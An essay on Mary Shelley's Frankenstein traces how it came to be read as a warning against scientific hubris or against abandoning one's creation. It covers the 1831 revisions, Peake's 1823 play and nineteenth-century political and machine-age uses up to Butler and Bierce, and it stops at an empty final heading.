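# Frankenstein and the fear of artificial intelligence: warning against hubris or defence of inquiry?

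## The novel and the two questions about it

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818) is an English novel about a student, Victor Frankenstein, who discovers how to give life to dead matter, makes a man-like being and runs away from it. People often call the being Frankenstein, but it has no name in the novel, and critics usually call it the creature.

People who write about artificial intelligence often cite the novel, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Skidelsky (2023) wrote that the story has come to stand for the danger and folly of trying to give machines human-like intelligence. On that view, the attempt itself is the mistake. The Star's opinion piece *Fight AI’s Frankenstein fate* (2025) argues that popular culture has misread Shelley, and that her real advice was "don’t walk away from what you create." The Liberator Magazine's *The New Monster* (2026) also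 takes her to be warning against abandonment, not curiosity. Critics can therefore use the novel to argue that AI companies should stop, while the companies can use it to argue that they should continue and take good care of what they make.

The disagreement conflates two questions. The first is whether the book is a warning at all. The second is whether, if it is, it warns against science itself or against something that Victor and the people around him did.

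### The book and its period

Shelley began the story at eighteen, in the wet summer of 1816 near Geneva, after Lord Byron suggested that everyone in their party write a ghost story. She published it anonymously in 1818, then released a revised edition under her own name in 1831, with a new introduction. The revisions affect how much Victor is to blame, so anyone quoting the book needs to know which edition they have. Project Gutenberg hosts both editions, plus a third copy whose catalogue page doesn't specify the edition.

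Her father, William Godwin (1756–1836), was a radical philosopher and novelist. Her mother, Mary Wollstonecraft (1759–1797), wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* and, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Shelley, Mary Wollstonecraft*, died eleven days after giving birth to her. Shelley dedicated the novel to Godwin.

Godwin belonged to the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement that trusted reason, science and education to improve human life. Byron and Shelley's husband, the poet Percy Shelley, belonged to Romanticism. That movement gave more weight to feeling, nature and imagination, and many of its writers doubted that reason alone could guide people. In Shelley's day, physical science was called natural philosophy, which in the novel includes chemistry, electricity and the study of the living body.

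Calling *Frankenstein* a Romantic novel does not establish that it is hostile to science, since Mary Shelley's family had ties to both Romanticism and the Enlightenment. Students and staff of Marymount University, in their notes to an online edition of *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*, describe the main treatise by her father, William Godwin, as a work for "the Enlightenment project of social improvement". They add that it deeply affected Romantic poets, including her husband, Percy Shelley.

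### The plot, by its decisions

At thirteen Victor picks up a book by Cornelius Agrippa, a Renaissance writer on magic. His father glances at the title page and calls it "sad trash" without saying why, so Victor reads on. He later thinks that a short explanation of how modern science had replaced Agrippa's ideas might have saved him. At the university of Ingolstadt a kindly professor, Waldman, wins him over to modern chemistry, and some years later he discovers how to animate lifeless matter. He hesitates for a long time over how to use the discovery, and considers starting with something simpler than a man. He decides on a man, and plans to make him about eight feet tall because working with small parts would be slower.

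Victor works for nearly two years, alone in a room at the top of the house, and stops writing to his family. He imagines a new species blessing him as its maker. In his account, he gives no sign of having thought about what will happen after the creature wakes.

One November night the creature opens its eyes. Victor had picked its features for their beauty, but now finds it hideous and leaves the room. He falls asleep, wakes to see it at his bedside with one hand stretched out, and runs again. The next day he comes back with his friend Henry Clerval, finds the rooms empty and claps his hands for joy. He then falls ill for months, and he does not go looking for the creature.

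Nearly two years after Victor makes the creature, someone strangles his young brother William outside Geneva. Victor glimpses the creature near the spot in a flash of lightning and is certain that it is the killer. But the court is trying Justine Moritz, a family servant, who had in her pocket a miniature portrait taken from William. Victor tells his family that she is innocent but tells the judges nothing, reasoning that they would take his story for raving. Justine is executed. His excuse has some merit, because when he tells a Genevan magistrate much later, the magistrate hears him out and then treats him as delirious. But Victor decides to stay silent before he has tried telling anyone.

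That summer the creature finds Victor on a glacier above Chamonix and tells him how it has lived. Villagers stoned it on sight. It hid in a hovel adjoining the cottage of the De Laceys, an exiled French family, watched them through a chink in the wall and secretly cut their firewood. It learned to speak by overhearing the lessons they gave a foreign guest. It read *Paradise Lost*, Plutarch and Goethe's *Werther*, as well as Victor's journal of the experiment, which was in the pocket of some clothes it had taken. When it approached the blind father, he received it kindly, but his son Felix came in and beat it with a stick. The creature says it could have torn Felix apart but held back. The family fled, and it burned down the cottage. On the road to Geneva it pulled a drowning girl from a river, and her companion shot it. Then it met William and hoped to bring him up as a friend, but when it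 heard his surname it killed him, and it later put the portrait in Justine's dress.

The creature asks Victor for a mate and promises to take her to South America, away from people. Victor feels for the first time that a maker owes something to what he has made, and he agrees. On one of the Orkney islands, with the work well advanced, he considers the consequences. The female might refuse to keep a bargain made before she existed. The pair might breed, and he would have secured his own peace by risking "the existence of the whole human race". He tears the unfinished body to pieces while the creature watches through the window.

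In revenge, the creature kills Clerval and then Victor's bride, Elizabeth, on the couple's wedding night. Victor chases it north across Russia and onto the frozen sea, where an expedition ship heading for the North Pole picks him up.

The story ends with two speeches aboard Captain Robert Walton's ship. Victor, dying, says he does not find his past conduct "blameable". He argues that he had a duty to make the creature happy but a greater one to humanity, and that he was right to refuse to make it a mate. He tells Walton to avoid ambition, even in science, then partly retracts this by adding "yet another may succeed." After his death the creature comes aboard and grieves over the body. It confesses its murders with loathing, and asks why nobody hates Felix, or the man who shot it. It plans to burn itself in the far north, so that no "curious and unhallowed wretch" can learn from its remains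 how to make another.

### Three narrators

Walton writes the whole book down in letters to his sister. The letters include Victor's story, which includes the creature's, and none of the three narrators is neutral.

Walton is an ambitious explorer who has been longing for a friend, and he adores his guest, Victor. (According to an editorial note on Hypothesis, a web annotation service, his praise is even more explicit in the 1831 text.) Victor reads Walton's notes and corrects them, chiefly to give "life and spirit" to his conversations with the creature. So the creature's great speeches on the glacier are given as Victor remembered and revised them. This damages the creature's case less than it might seem to, because Victor detests the creature and warns Walton against its eloquence, yet still passes on its strong argument against him. Walton also hears the final speech himself, in which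 the creature repeats its main claim, that it was fit for love until "wrenched by misery to vice and hatred".

Victor does not hold to one moral either. He warns Walton "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". A few pages later he gives a narrower rule, that a study is wrong if it weakens a person's affections. Then, when the sailors want to turn back from the ice, he shames them as cowards and urges them to "be more than men", even though he has renounced overreaching. Anyone who presents one of these lines as Shelley's opinion should give a reason for choosing it over the others.

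### Is it a warning?

The 1818 preface and the response of early readers provide evidence beyond what the characters say. According to the preface, the hero's opinions are not the author's, and the story should not be taken as "prejudicing any philosophical doctrine of whatever kind". Its only stated moral aim is to show the worth of domestic affection and of virtue in general. The preface also says that the book began partly as amusement. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, its first readers took it for an especially intense Gothic tale, or tale of terror.

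The preface deserves only moderate weight. Percy Shelley wrote it in the author's voice, and he had good reason to make an anonymous book about a man creating life sound harmless. The preface does little more than stop readers from simply inferring Mary Shelley's beliefs from Victor's regrets.

The title page is better evidence. In the 1818 edition, each of the three volumes carries the lines from *Paradise Lost* in which Adam asks God whether he ever requested to be made, so the reader meets the creature's complaint before Victor has said anything. Together with the deaths that follow from Victor's choices, this makes it hard to maintain that the book warns against nothing, though it is harder to say what it warns against.

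### Four candidate faults

Victor's first possible fault is making the creature at all. On this hubris reading, he attempts something humans should not attempt. The evidence for it includes Victor's own warnings, the creature's wish to leave no instructions for making another, and the creature's body, which terrifies people before he has harmed anyone, as if the trouble were built in. Of Victor's possible faults, only this one implicates science itself, or at least some kinds of it. A more extreme, anti-Enlightenment version holds that the novel attacks reason as such. That version must account for Waldman, a working chemist who is one of the kindest people in the book, and for Victor's complaint that nobody taught him modern science early enough.

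Perhaps the problem was instead Victor's secrecy and haste. Physics Today's *The lessons of Frankenstein* (2018), a review of an essay collection, reports the view of one contributor, Kevin Esvelt, that Victor went wrong by working apart from other scientists, who could have assessed the risks. Much in the novel supports this view. Victor made the creature large so that he could work faster, and he admits that it was already ugly while unfinished, which a colleague might have pointed out to him. But sharing a plan is different from sharing a method, and Victor's refusal to tell Walton how he made the creature looks like the most responsible thing he does.

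According to the abandonment reading, Victor's fault was deserting the creature. Megan Halpern, in the same collection, argues that the creature "was not dangerous until it was abandoned". She applies the point to intelligent robots, arguing that building one may be no crime, but building one without taking responsibility for it might be. The firewood, the restraint with Felix and the rescue at the river all support her, as does Victor's dying admission that he owed the creature its well-being. The weakness in this reading is that most of what we know about the creature's early goodness comes from the creature itself, in a speech meant to win it a mate. The creature also recalls feeling "exultation and hellish triumph" over William's body, and tells Walton that it chose evil willingly.

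Last, the blame may lie with everybody else. Villagers, Felix and the man at the river all attack a being that has done them no harm, and the one adult who listens to it is blind. Justine's trial shows the same readiness to condemn, even when the accused is human. The judges convict her on circumstantial evidence, and a priest threatens her with hell until she confesses to a murder she did not commit. Even Skidelsky, who presents the story as a metaphor for the folly of making such things, describes the creature as "driven mad by human cruelty and isolation". If society is the main culprit, the lesson is hardly about scientists. But blaming society does not explain why Victor, who knew exactly what the creature was, was the first to run from it.

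These faults can all be real at once. The dispute is over which one caused the disaster, and that depends on what would have happened if Victor had stayed with the creature. The hubris reading holds only if disaster would have followed anyway, while the abandonment reading holds only if he would have averted most of it. Shelley never shows this. She comes closest in the creature's talk with old De Lacey, which goes well for a few minutes until Felix comes in and interrupts them.

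## How the story became a warning against presumption, 1818 to 1831

Two of the first reviewers of *Frankenstein* complained that it had no moral. John Wilson Croker, a conservative critic writing in the *Quarterly Review* for January 1818, called it a "tissue of horrible and disgusting absurdity" that "inculcates no lesson of conduct, manners, or morality". An anonymous reviewer in the *British Critic* that April found "neither principle, object, nor moral" in it. Neither reviewer was neutral. Croker used the book's dedication to Godwin to attack Godwin's followers, and the other reviewer had heard that the author was a woman and thought this made the book worse.

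The British Critic's reviewer nevertheless felt sorry for the creature, calling it "a very pitiable and ill-used monster" and Victor its "undutiful father". The reviewer was also inclined to support its request for a wife. Within months of publication, then, the review contained most of the reading that faults Victor for abandoning the creature, but the reviewer did not count this as a moral. A moral seems to have meant a lesson that would improve a respectable reader's conduct, and the creature had learned its ethics partly from books the reviewer considered adulterous and atheistical.

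By March 1818, the women's magazine *La Belle Assemblée* had printed the hubris reading. It is one of eight periodicals listed in *Early Reviews*, part of the University of Pennsylvania's online edition of the novel. The reviewer would almost have called the book impious without its preface, and hoped the author meant to teach that "the presumptive works of man must be frightful, vile, and horrible". The reviewer doubted that every reader would see this, and so recommended that women take that meaning from the book. The reviewer seems to have been trying more to make the novel respectable than to interpret it.

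The *Edinburgh Magazine* guessed more tentatively that the author might want to show that "the powers of man have been wisely limited". Its reviewer still disliked hearing a human being called "Creator", and admired the creature's natural kindness and the account of how other people spoiled it.

Walter Scott, the poet and novelist, praised the book warmly in *Blackwood's Edinburgh Magazine*, thinking Percy Shelley had written it. He put it in a class of fiction that changes the laws of nature to explore how people would then feel and act, and he didn't look for a lesson about science. Scott had intended to review the novel for the *Quarterly*, where his praise would have replaced Croker's attack.

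Percy Shelley wrote a review in 1817 and found a moral in the novel: "Treat a person ill, and he will become wicked." In this moral he blamed everyone who mistreats the creature, but did not object to making it. He knew the author's intentions better than any other reviewer, though he also had reason to defend his wife's book. His review had no effect on the early argument because it stayed unpublished until ten years after his death. *The Athenaeum* printed it on 10 November 1832, according to Lit Hub's *Read Percy Shelley's Review of Mary Shelley's Frankenstein*.

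### Peake's play

In 1823 a London theatre, the English Opera House, began advertising the moral that *La Belle Assemblée* had hoped for. On 28 July it opened Richard Brinsley Peake's *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein*, the first stage version of the story. *An Early Conflict Involving the Production of R. B. Peake's Presumption* (Forry, 1985) recounts that the playbills announced a "striking moral", the fatal result of presumption that tries to go "beyond prescribed depths" into the mysteries of nature. According to an editorial note, *the living monument of presumption*, nobody in the play speaks the word "presumption", so audiences got it from the title and the playbills.

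The script does support the title, though. Before the experiment, Victor's servant Fritz, a comic character Peake invented, guesses that his master is raising the Devil "like Dr. Faustus". When the creature comes to life, Peake copies Shelley's description almost word for word, including the yellow eye, the pearly teeth and Victor's "breathless horror and disgust". Peake then has Victor add that a flash of insight "tells me my attempt was impious". In the novel, Victor is revolted by the creature's looks at this point, but he draws no religious conclusion.

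Peake also changed what Victor does next. In the novel, he runs away from a being that has only reached out a hand. In the play, he locks the laboratory door and the creature smashes through it. It approaches him with "gestures of conciliation", and Victor threatens it with a sword. The creature snaps the blade, throws him to the floor and leaves through the window. Victor still treats it badly, but he does not desert it, because the creature is the one who leaves. People who knew only the play would have had little reason to read the story as one about abandonment.

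The creature cannot speak in Peake's version, which removes the novel's main argument against Victor. It cannot say that it was once benevolent, or ask what its maker owes it. Peake may have silenced it for theatrical reasons, since T. P. Cooke, who played the creature, was an athletic performer with a gift for mime. Cooke's acting preserved some sympathy for the creature. He tried to catch musical notes out of the air, and the reviewer for *The Times* disliked these gentle moments because they blurred the lesson. At the end, an avalanche buries Victor and the creature together before either can give a final account of himself.

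Public hostility gave the theatre a reason to advertise a moral. Forry shows that reviewers kept bringing up the Shelleys, Godwin and Byron, and that within a week of the first night, leaflets were warning Londoners not to take their wives and families. The manager, Samuel James Arnold, replied that the Lord Chamberlain, the official who licensed plays, would never have passed an immoral one. But Peake had chosen his title before the leaflets appeared. Forry's *The Hideous Progenies of Richard Brinsley Peake* includes a letter of 22 July, six days before the first night, in which Godwin tells his daughter the play's full title. Peake may have expected trouble, or he may have wanted a plain lesson for a melodrama.

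The reviewer for *The Examiner* immediately objected to hearing "the pursuit of attainable knowledge" called impious or presumptuous, so the argument over whether the story condemns inquiry is at least as old as the first stage version. The reviewer also half-seriously read the play as a satire on British rule in Ireland, an early example of the political borrowings of the story that later became common.

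The play probably reached far more people than the first edition had. Wheeler (2018) gives that edition's print run as only 500 copies. The play ran for 37 performances in its first season, and London theatres revived it every year until 1830. Shelley saw it on 29 August 1823 and wrote to a friend that she was "much amused" and that the audience seemed breathless with eagerness. Chemers, in *Presumption*, finds that later plays and films also charge Victor with presuming to take God's creative role.

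### What Shelley changed in 1831

Eight years after the play, Shelley revised the novel for a series of reprints called Standard Novels. In her new *Author's Introduction*, she explained how she came to write it and assured readers that she had mainly altered the style and had not "introduced any new ideas or circumstances". This is untrue. James (2018) compared the two texts in *Frankenstein 1818 and 1831* and listed 44 places with major changes, most of them longer than a sentence. In *Revising Frankenstein*, the literary scholar Anne Mellor (1988) calls Shelley's assurance "a defensive lie".

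Four of the changes give a sense of the whole:

| Passage | 1818 text | 1831 text |
|---|---|---|
| Why Victor tells Walton his story | It may "enlarge your faculties and understanding" | Walton may "deduce an apt moral" |
| Victor's father and the book by Agrippa | Victor complains that teachers neglect their chances to guide pupils | His father "was not scientific" |
| Waldman's lecture on chemistry | Victor goes away "highly pleased" | Victor hears words "enounced to destroy me" |
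| Elizabeth, Victor's future wife | His cousin | A nobleman's orphaned daughter whom Victor's mother finds in a peasant's cottage |

The change to Victor's education makes his father less responsible. In 1818 the father knows enough to build a small electrical machine and fly a kite in a storm, so his failure to explain what is wrong with Agrippa looks careless. In 1831 he is ignorant of science. A visiting man of science, who happens to be there when lightning strikes a tree, explains electricity and galvanism, the supposed power of electricity to stir dead tissue. Victor's complaint in 1818 about his father's failure implied that better teaching might have prevented the disaster. Without that complaint, the 1831 novel offers less support for the idea that the cure for Victor's kind of science is more and better science.

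Waldman behaves much as before, but Victor now remembers him differently. He says that during the lecture his soul was "grappling with a palpable enemy". Mellor concludes that the professor has become a kind of Mephistopheles, the devil who tempts Faust. That slightly overstates the change, because Waldman is menacing only in Victor's hindsight.

With the same hindsight, the 1831 narrator attributes his ruin to destiny. When the young Victor gives up natural philosophy for mathematics, the narrator calls the change a last effort by his guardian angel, and adds that "Destiny was too potent". He blames his later return to chemistry on chance, or rather on "the Angel of Destruction". Mellor takes this to mean that Victor could have chosen otherwise in the 1818 text but cannot in the 1831 text. She overstates the contrast somewhat, since in the 1818 text Victor already calls natural philosophy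 the "genius" that regulated his fate, but he says such things far more often in 1831.

Mellor expects the objection that Victor is only making excuses. She answers that Elizabeth and Justine talk in the same way in the 1831 edition, so the fatalism must be Shelley's. Her examples are not very strong. Justine's wish to submit patiently to the will of Heaven is ordinary Christian resignation. Elizabeth writes that the family's "placid home" obeys the same unchanging laws as the lake and the mountains, shortly before the creature starts destroying that home. Shelley may well have wanted readers to notice that Elizabeth is wrong.

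Other additions fit the hubris reading much better. Walton now says that the knowledge he seeks is worth far more than one man's life, and Victor weeps and begs him to "dash the cup" from his lips. Victor calls his experiments "unhallowed arts" and the creature a "living monument of presumption and rash ignorance", which brings the word from Peake's title into the novel. According to Mellor, Victor's "only error" is now his decision to make a human being, whereas in the 1818 text he was also at fault for failing to love and care for the creature.

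That last claim is hard to reconcile with another passage Shelley added, in which Victor recalls that his parents felt deeply "what they owed towards the being to which they had given life", and that his happiness or misery depended on whether they did their duty by him. Mellor admits that this passage reflects badly on Victor, and it states a maker's obligations as plainly as anything in the book. Elizabeth's new origins have a similar effect, because in the revised text Victor's parents take in a child they did not make and owe nothing to, a few chapters before their son runs away from his own creation. The 1831 novel therefore strengthens both the abandonment reading and the hubris reading, in different places.

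Crossref-it.info's study guide *More on some differences between the texts of 1818 and 1831* notes that the 1831 edition also omits the title-page lines from *Paradise Lost*. Those lines had introduced readers to the creature's grievance before the story began, whereas readers in 1831 first met the author's account of a nightmare.

### The remark about mocking the Creator

In the introduction, which she signed, Shelley describes lying awake in 1816 and seeing a "pale student of unhallowed arts" beside the thing he has put together. She writes that it must be frightful, because nothing could be more frightful than a human attempt "to mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world". "Mock" here means imitate, perhaps with some sense of insult. This sentence supports the hubris reading more directly than any other Shelley wrote in her own voice.

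Shelley wrote the 1831 introduction fifteen years after the night it describes, however, and she was explaining why the idea scared her. She says that she wanted a story to "curdle the blood", which is a different aim from judging natural philosophy. Her nightmare also contains Victor's other fault, which is deserting what he makes. The student rushes away from his work, hopes that the spark of life will go out if he leaves it alone, and goes to sleep. Shelley, by contrast, tells her own creation, the novel, to "go forth and prosper", and admits to an affection for this "hideous progeny".

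### Why she revised it

Mellor argues that Shelley's beliefs had changed. After the first edition, two of her children, her husband and then Byron died, and a close friend betrayed her. In 1827 she told that friend, Jane Williams Hogg, that she felt "the power of Destiny" pressing on her more every day, though in the same letter she exempted her "moods of mind", which she was trying to keep independent of destiny. Mellor's explanation accounts well for Victor's fatalism and for the colder, more powerful nature in the revised Alpine scenes, but it does not explain why Shelley gave Walton a lesson to learn. A warning against overreaching assumes that people can choose to stop, so someone who had simply come to believe in fate would have had less reason to add one.

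Shelley may also have revised the novel out of caution. In the 1810s two surgeons had quarrelled publicly over whether life was anything more than organised matter, and one of them, the materialist William Lawrence, was a friend of the Shelleys. According to Underhill's (2011) notes on an essay by the critic Marilyn Butler, Butler connects the 1818 novel to this quarrel and finds more stress on religion and on Victor's remorse in the 1831 edition. Shelley had good reason to be careful, because reviewers had called the book close to impious, protesters had attacked the play, and the new edition carried her name. Caution would explain the religious language, her insistence that she had changed nothing of substance, and, according to Crossref-it.info, her removal of many references to new science.

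But Mary Shelley was not careful throughout. The revised novel mentions galvanism where the 1818 text had only electricity. In the introduction she reports Byron and Percy Shelley discussing whether someone might manufacture the parts of a creature and give them "vital warmth", which is an odd thing for a frightened author to volunteer. A universe run by blind destiny would not have reassured the pious reviewers of 1818 either, so prudence explains some of the new vocabulary better than it explains the new philosophy.

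The influence of the stage explains the least about the 1831 revisions, but the evidence for it is the most specific. The editorial note *the living monument of presumption* argues that Shelley could not have written that phrase without thinking of Peake's title, and suggests that this may be the only place in the novel where she responds to its reception. The "apt moral" may also owe something to the playbills, although any author might have added it. Peake's play cannot explain the unscientific father, the emphasis on destiny or the adoption of Elizabeth.

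Mary Shelley had the idea of revising the novel before she saw Peake's play. Crossref-it.info records that in 1823, while still in Italy, she annotated a copy, presumably for a new edition, and gave it to a friend. This was also well before her 1827 letter about destiny, although the date does not show what kind of changes she had in mind. According to James, the text she revised in 1831 was an 1823 reprint with changes of its own, so some of the differences from 1818 are older than the 1831 revision.

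Grief probably explains most of the fatalism, caution much of the piety, and Peake one memorable phrase. None of this proves that Shelley came to think Victor's science was wrong in itself. But later readers mostly read the revised version. In the Romantic Circles list of major editions up to 1996, every edition after the first two is based on the 1831 text unless otherwise noted. For well over a century, then, readers usually found the remark about mocking the Creator at the front of the novel, but not Adam's question to God.

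## Nineteenth-century uses: slaves, crowds and machines

On 16 March 1824, less than eight months after Peake's play opened, the foreign secretary, George Canning, brought the story into a House of Commons debate on slavery. He was explaining how the government meant to improve the condition of enslaved people in the West Indies without freeing them at once. To free them suddenly, he said, would be to raise up a creature like the one in "a recent romance". Its hero builds a human form with the strength of a giant, cannot give it "a perception of right and wrong", and finds out too late what he has done. Canning did not name the book or its author, and evidently expected members to recognise it.

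His comparison makes Parliament the maker and freedom the spark of life. It depends on his assertion that an enslaved man had an adult's body and passions but "the intellect only of a child". The novel is a poor source for this argument, because Shelley's creature knows right from wrong. It condemns its own murders, and when it overhears a history lesson on the conquest of America, it weeps for the original inhabitants. It also soon outgrows a child's intellect, learning to speak and read in little more than a year. Canning changed the order of events too. In his version the maker recoils when he discovers the creature's power to do harm, whereas Victor runs from a being that has not yet hurt anyone. The mute creature of Peake's play would have suited the speech better, although the word "romance" suggests that Canning had the book in mind.

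Canning also aimed the comparison at a plan that his opponent had just disowned. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the anti-slavery side in the Commons, called across the table that he wanted to free only the children of existing slaves. Canning said he was happy to hear it, then warned against immediate emancipation anyway. His argument against Buxton's actual plan was that parents might resent their free children and find their own slavery intolerable. The comparison with the creature did not fit that plan, since a child born free could have been taught from the start.

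Canning objected to releasing people before anyone had instructed them, not to anyone's presumption. That sounds rather like the abandonment reading, and the measures he announced for Trinidad included religious teaching, a ban on whipping women and a right for slaves to buy their freedom. But he wanted to leave the improvement to the slaveholders, who had themselves withheld whatever education enslaved people lacked. In the novel, Victor comes to believe that he had a duty to make the creature happy, and he never claims that he should have kept it in bondage until it was ready.

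### Crowds and workers

The literary critic Chris Baldick, in *In Frankenstein's Shadow* (1987), explains why a politician could use the story so easily. Political writers were calling rebellious populations monsters before Shelley was born. Edmund Burke, the best-known British opponent of the French Revolution, warned in a 1790 book of a political monster that devours the people who produced it. Shelley's mother wrote one of the first replies. Baldick finds nineteenth-century authors using the image for revolution, reform and industrial unrest. In his view, modern readers have narrowed the story by taking it to be mainly about technology.

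Cartoonists referred to Frankenstein by name. The comic magazine *Punch* printed "The Irish Frankenstein" in 1843, when Daniel O'Connell was holding enormous meetings to demand the repeal of Ireland's union with Britain. In 1866 the magazine's chief artist, John Tenniel, drew "The Brummagem Frankenstein", in which John Bright, a radical MP for Birmingham, tiptoes past a gigantic working man while stammering that he has no fear of votes for all men. Tenniel reused the title "The Irish Frankenstein" in 1882, after assassins stabbed two senior officials to death in Dublin's Phoenix Park. His cartoon shows the Irish leader Charles Stewart Parnell cowering before a masked giant with a bloody knife.

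In each of these drawings the maker is a politician and the monster is a following he cannot control. The jokes work only if the politician, rather than hunger, rent or exclusion from the vote, created his followers' anger. The cartoonists also left out everything that happens to Shelley's creature between its waking and its first murder, so their monsters have no grievance.

Elizabeth Gaskell restored that grievance in *Mary Barton* (1848), her novel of industrial Manchester. John Barton, a mill worker, has gone to London with a petition from the Chartists, a mass movement for working men's political rights, and come home humiliated. He goes hungry, takes opium to forget it, and broods on why rich and poor live so far apart. The narrator, using the maker's name for the creature, then compares the actions of the uneducated to those of "Frankenstein, that monster of many human qualities",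 who has no soul and no knowledge of good and evil.

So far this is nearly what Canning said, down to the missing moral sense. But Gaskell then asks, "Why have we made them what they are", a powerful monster without the means to be happy? Her "we" are the educated and comfortable, whom she blames for leaving the poor untaught and for becoming their enemies as soon as they begin to act. The rest of the chapter gives some support to this charge. The mill owners need to fill a foreign order cheaply because a continental competitor may undercut them, but they refuse to explain this to the weavers, who see only rich men offering starvation wages. The weavers strike. Some strikers beat the even poorer men who come from the country to replace them, and Gaskell condemns that too. Barton eventually murders a mill owner's son.

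Shelley's text supports Gaskell's question about the makers much better than it supports her description of the monster. The creature tells Victor that misery made it a fiend, and Percy Shelley found the same moral in the book. Nothing in the novel suggests that the creature has no soul. Gaskell does not keep to her description either. In her comparison the people look at their conquerors with "mute reproach", but two paragraphs later Barton has a rough eloquence that stirs his fellow workers, and she says that his visionary politics show "a soul". The monster in her metaphor is close to the silent one on the stage. Barton, who can explain what has been done to him and still does terrible harm, is much closer to Shelley's creature.

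Canning and Gaskell started from almost the same false summary of the creature, but Canning used it to justify delay by the people in power, while Gaskell used it to accuse them.

### Machines, with and without the name

Gaskell compared organised labour to steam because both needed an intelligent will to direct them. Thirteen years earlier Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who praised the factory system, had hoped that machinery would defeat organised labour. In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) he celebrated the self-acting mule, a machine that spun cotton with far less help from skilled spinners. The Manchester engineer Richard Roberts had designed it after mill owners asked him for a way to beat strikes. Workers called it the Iron Man, and Ure wrote that it had come from the hands of a "modern Prometheus" to restore order among the working classes.

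Those two words are also the subtitle of *Frankenstein*, but Ure mentions neither the novel nor its characters. Inventors were often compared to Prometheus, who in Greek myth made humans from clay and stole fire for them. The philosopher Immanuel Kant had already used almost the same phrase for Benjamin Franklin in the 1750s. If Ure did have Shelley in mind, he reversed her story. His artificial man does what its owners want and terrifies the workers. The monster in his passage is the spinners' union, a Hydra that the Iron Man strangles while still in its own cradle, as the infant Hercules strangled the snakes.

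Ure had better reason than most to notice a resemblance to Victor. EconoSpeak's *SCIOD 7* (2014), an article on an economics blog, recounts how in November 1818 he and an anatomist named Jeffray ran electric current through the body of Clydesdale, a murderer who had hung on the gallows for nearly an hour. The face twisted into what Ure took for rage, horror and ghastly smiles. Several spectators had to leave, and one fainted. Ure thought the current might have revived the man if nobody had first cut into his neck and spine. He conceded that reviving a murderer was hardly desirable, but thought it would have been pardonable for the sake of science. A wood engraving of the scene illustrates Nordmann's *Victor Frankenstein’s Technoscientific Dream of Reason*. Ure cannot have been Victor's model, though, because the novel came out months before the experiment.

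Ure later described the ideal factory as a body too, a "vast automaton" with mechanical and intellectual organs under a single self-regulating power. As EconoSpeak points out, the workers would become "mere overlookers of machines". Ure said openly that he expected the self-acting mule to put most male cotton spinners out of work and leave the job to adolescents and children.

Karl Marx mocked Ure as the poet of the automatic factory and then borrowed his imagery. In *Capital* (1867) he describes a "mechanical monster whose body fills whole factories", with giant limbs that move slowly at first and then frenziedly. EconoSpeak reads the passage as a critical tribute to Ure with the politics reversed. It sounds like Frankenstein, but Marx does not use the name there, and he finds a different fault from Victor's. He separated the machine from the use that capitalists made of it, and complained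 that early machine-breakers had not yet learned to do so. On his account, the workers' trouble comes from how the owner uses a machine he firmly controls, not from its invention or from its owner deserting it.

In *The Autocrat of the Breakfast-Table* (1858), the American essayist Oliver Wendell Holmes likened a mechanical calculator to Frankenstein's monster. His talkative narrator tells of a lecturer who unknowingly made the same clever remark to the same woman twice, years apart. The narrator says a sound brain should always give the same result from the same inputs, like the calculating machine of the English mathematician Charles Babbage. He then calls that machine "A Frankenstein-monster", without brains or heart and "too stupid to make a blunder".

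Holmes is making fun of mathematicians here, not warning about computers. He thinks skill at arithmetic cannot be worth much if a machine can do the work of three or four human calculators, and he says this consoles him for his own weakness with numbers. His monster does not escape or hurt anyone, and it "never grows any wiser or better" however many sums it does. Shelley's creature was also built by someone, but it is otherwise nearly the opposite, since it starts out knowing nothing and goes on to read Milton.

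Samuel Butler feared the growth that Holmes ruled out. In June 1863, while running a sheep farm in New Zealand, he published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" under a pen name in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* had come out less than four years earlier. Butler argued that machines were developing as animals had, but much faster, because people kept selecting and improving them. He believed humans were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs were to humans. He thought the machines would probably treat us well, since they would need us to feed and repair them. Even so, he ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine.

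Butler developed the argument in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years after reading a treatise by one of their professors. The novel includes long extracts from the treatise. To the objection that machines are not conscious, the professor replies that living things were once barely conscious either, so the present state of machines does not show that they will never become conscious. To the objection that machines cannot reproduce, he replies that red clover needs bees to reproduce, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system, and humans could do for machines what bees do for clover. He also doubts that people could give up machines, because they already depend on them to stay alive.

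It is hard to judge how seriously Butler meant this. His second newspaper piece, published in 1865, treated machines as extra limbs that make people more capable, and in *Erewhon* another writer uses that idea to answer the professor. But the reasoning does not depend on his sincerity. The computing pioneer Alan Turing later referred to *Erewhon* when he discussed machines taking control.

Butler does not name Frankenstein in either the letter or the treatise, and his argument has a different structure from Shelley's plot. In his account, thousands of people each make a small, useful improvement to machines, and the danger comes from the sum. There is no single maker, no night on which the thing wakes and no desertion. The hubris reading does not fit, because none of the improvers attempts anything outrageous. The abandonment reading fits even worse, because people tend their machines more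 and more devotedly. The one close parallel is Victor's decision in Orkney to destroy the female creature for fear that the pair will breed. Like Butler, he fears a new kind of being that multiplies and displaces humanity.

Ambrose Bierce's short story "Moxon's Master" (1899) went back to a lone inventor. Moxon tells the narrator that machines can think, and that consciousness may arise wherever matter moves in rhythm, but he will not show him what is in his workshop. The narrator comes back that night in a storm and finds Moxon playing chess against a squat, powerful figure in a red fez. When Moxon announces checkmate, the figure shudders, leaps across the table and strangles him, and the house burns down.

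Bierce's readers would have known of the chess-playing automaton in Turkish dress that Johann Maelzel had exhibited in Europe and America. It was a fraud with a human player hidden inside. According to EconoSpeak, Ure wrote about it in 1835 as though it really imitated intelligence, apparently unaware that many people suspected a hoax. Bierce imagines a genuine version, though his narrator says at the end that he is less sure than he once was of what he saw.

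Like Butler, Bierce does not mention Frankenstein. The secret workshop, the maker working alone and the strangling all resemble the novel. But Moxon has not abandoned his creation, and is with it when it kills him. It seems to kill him because it lost a game, which gives the reader no reason to pity it. If the story has a moral, it is closer to the one on Peake's playbills than to the creature's speech on the glacier.

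### Did anyone draw a lesson about science?

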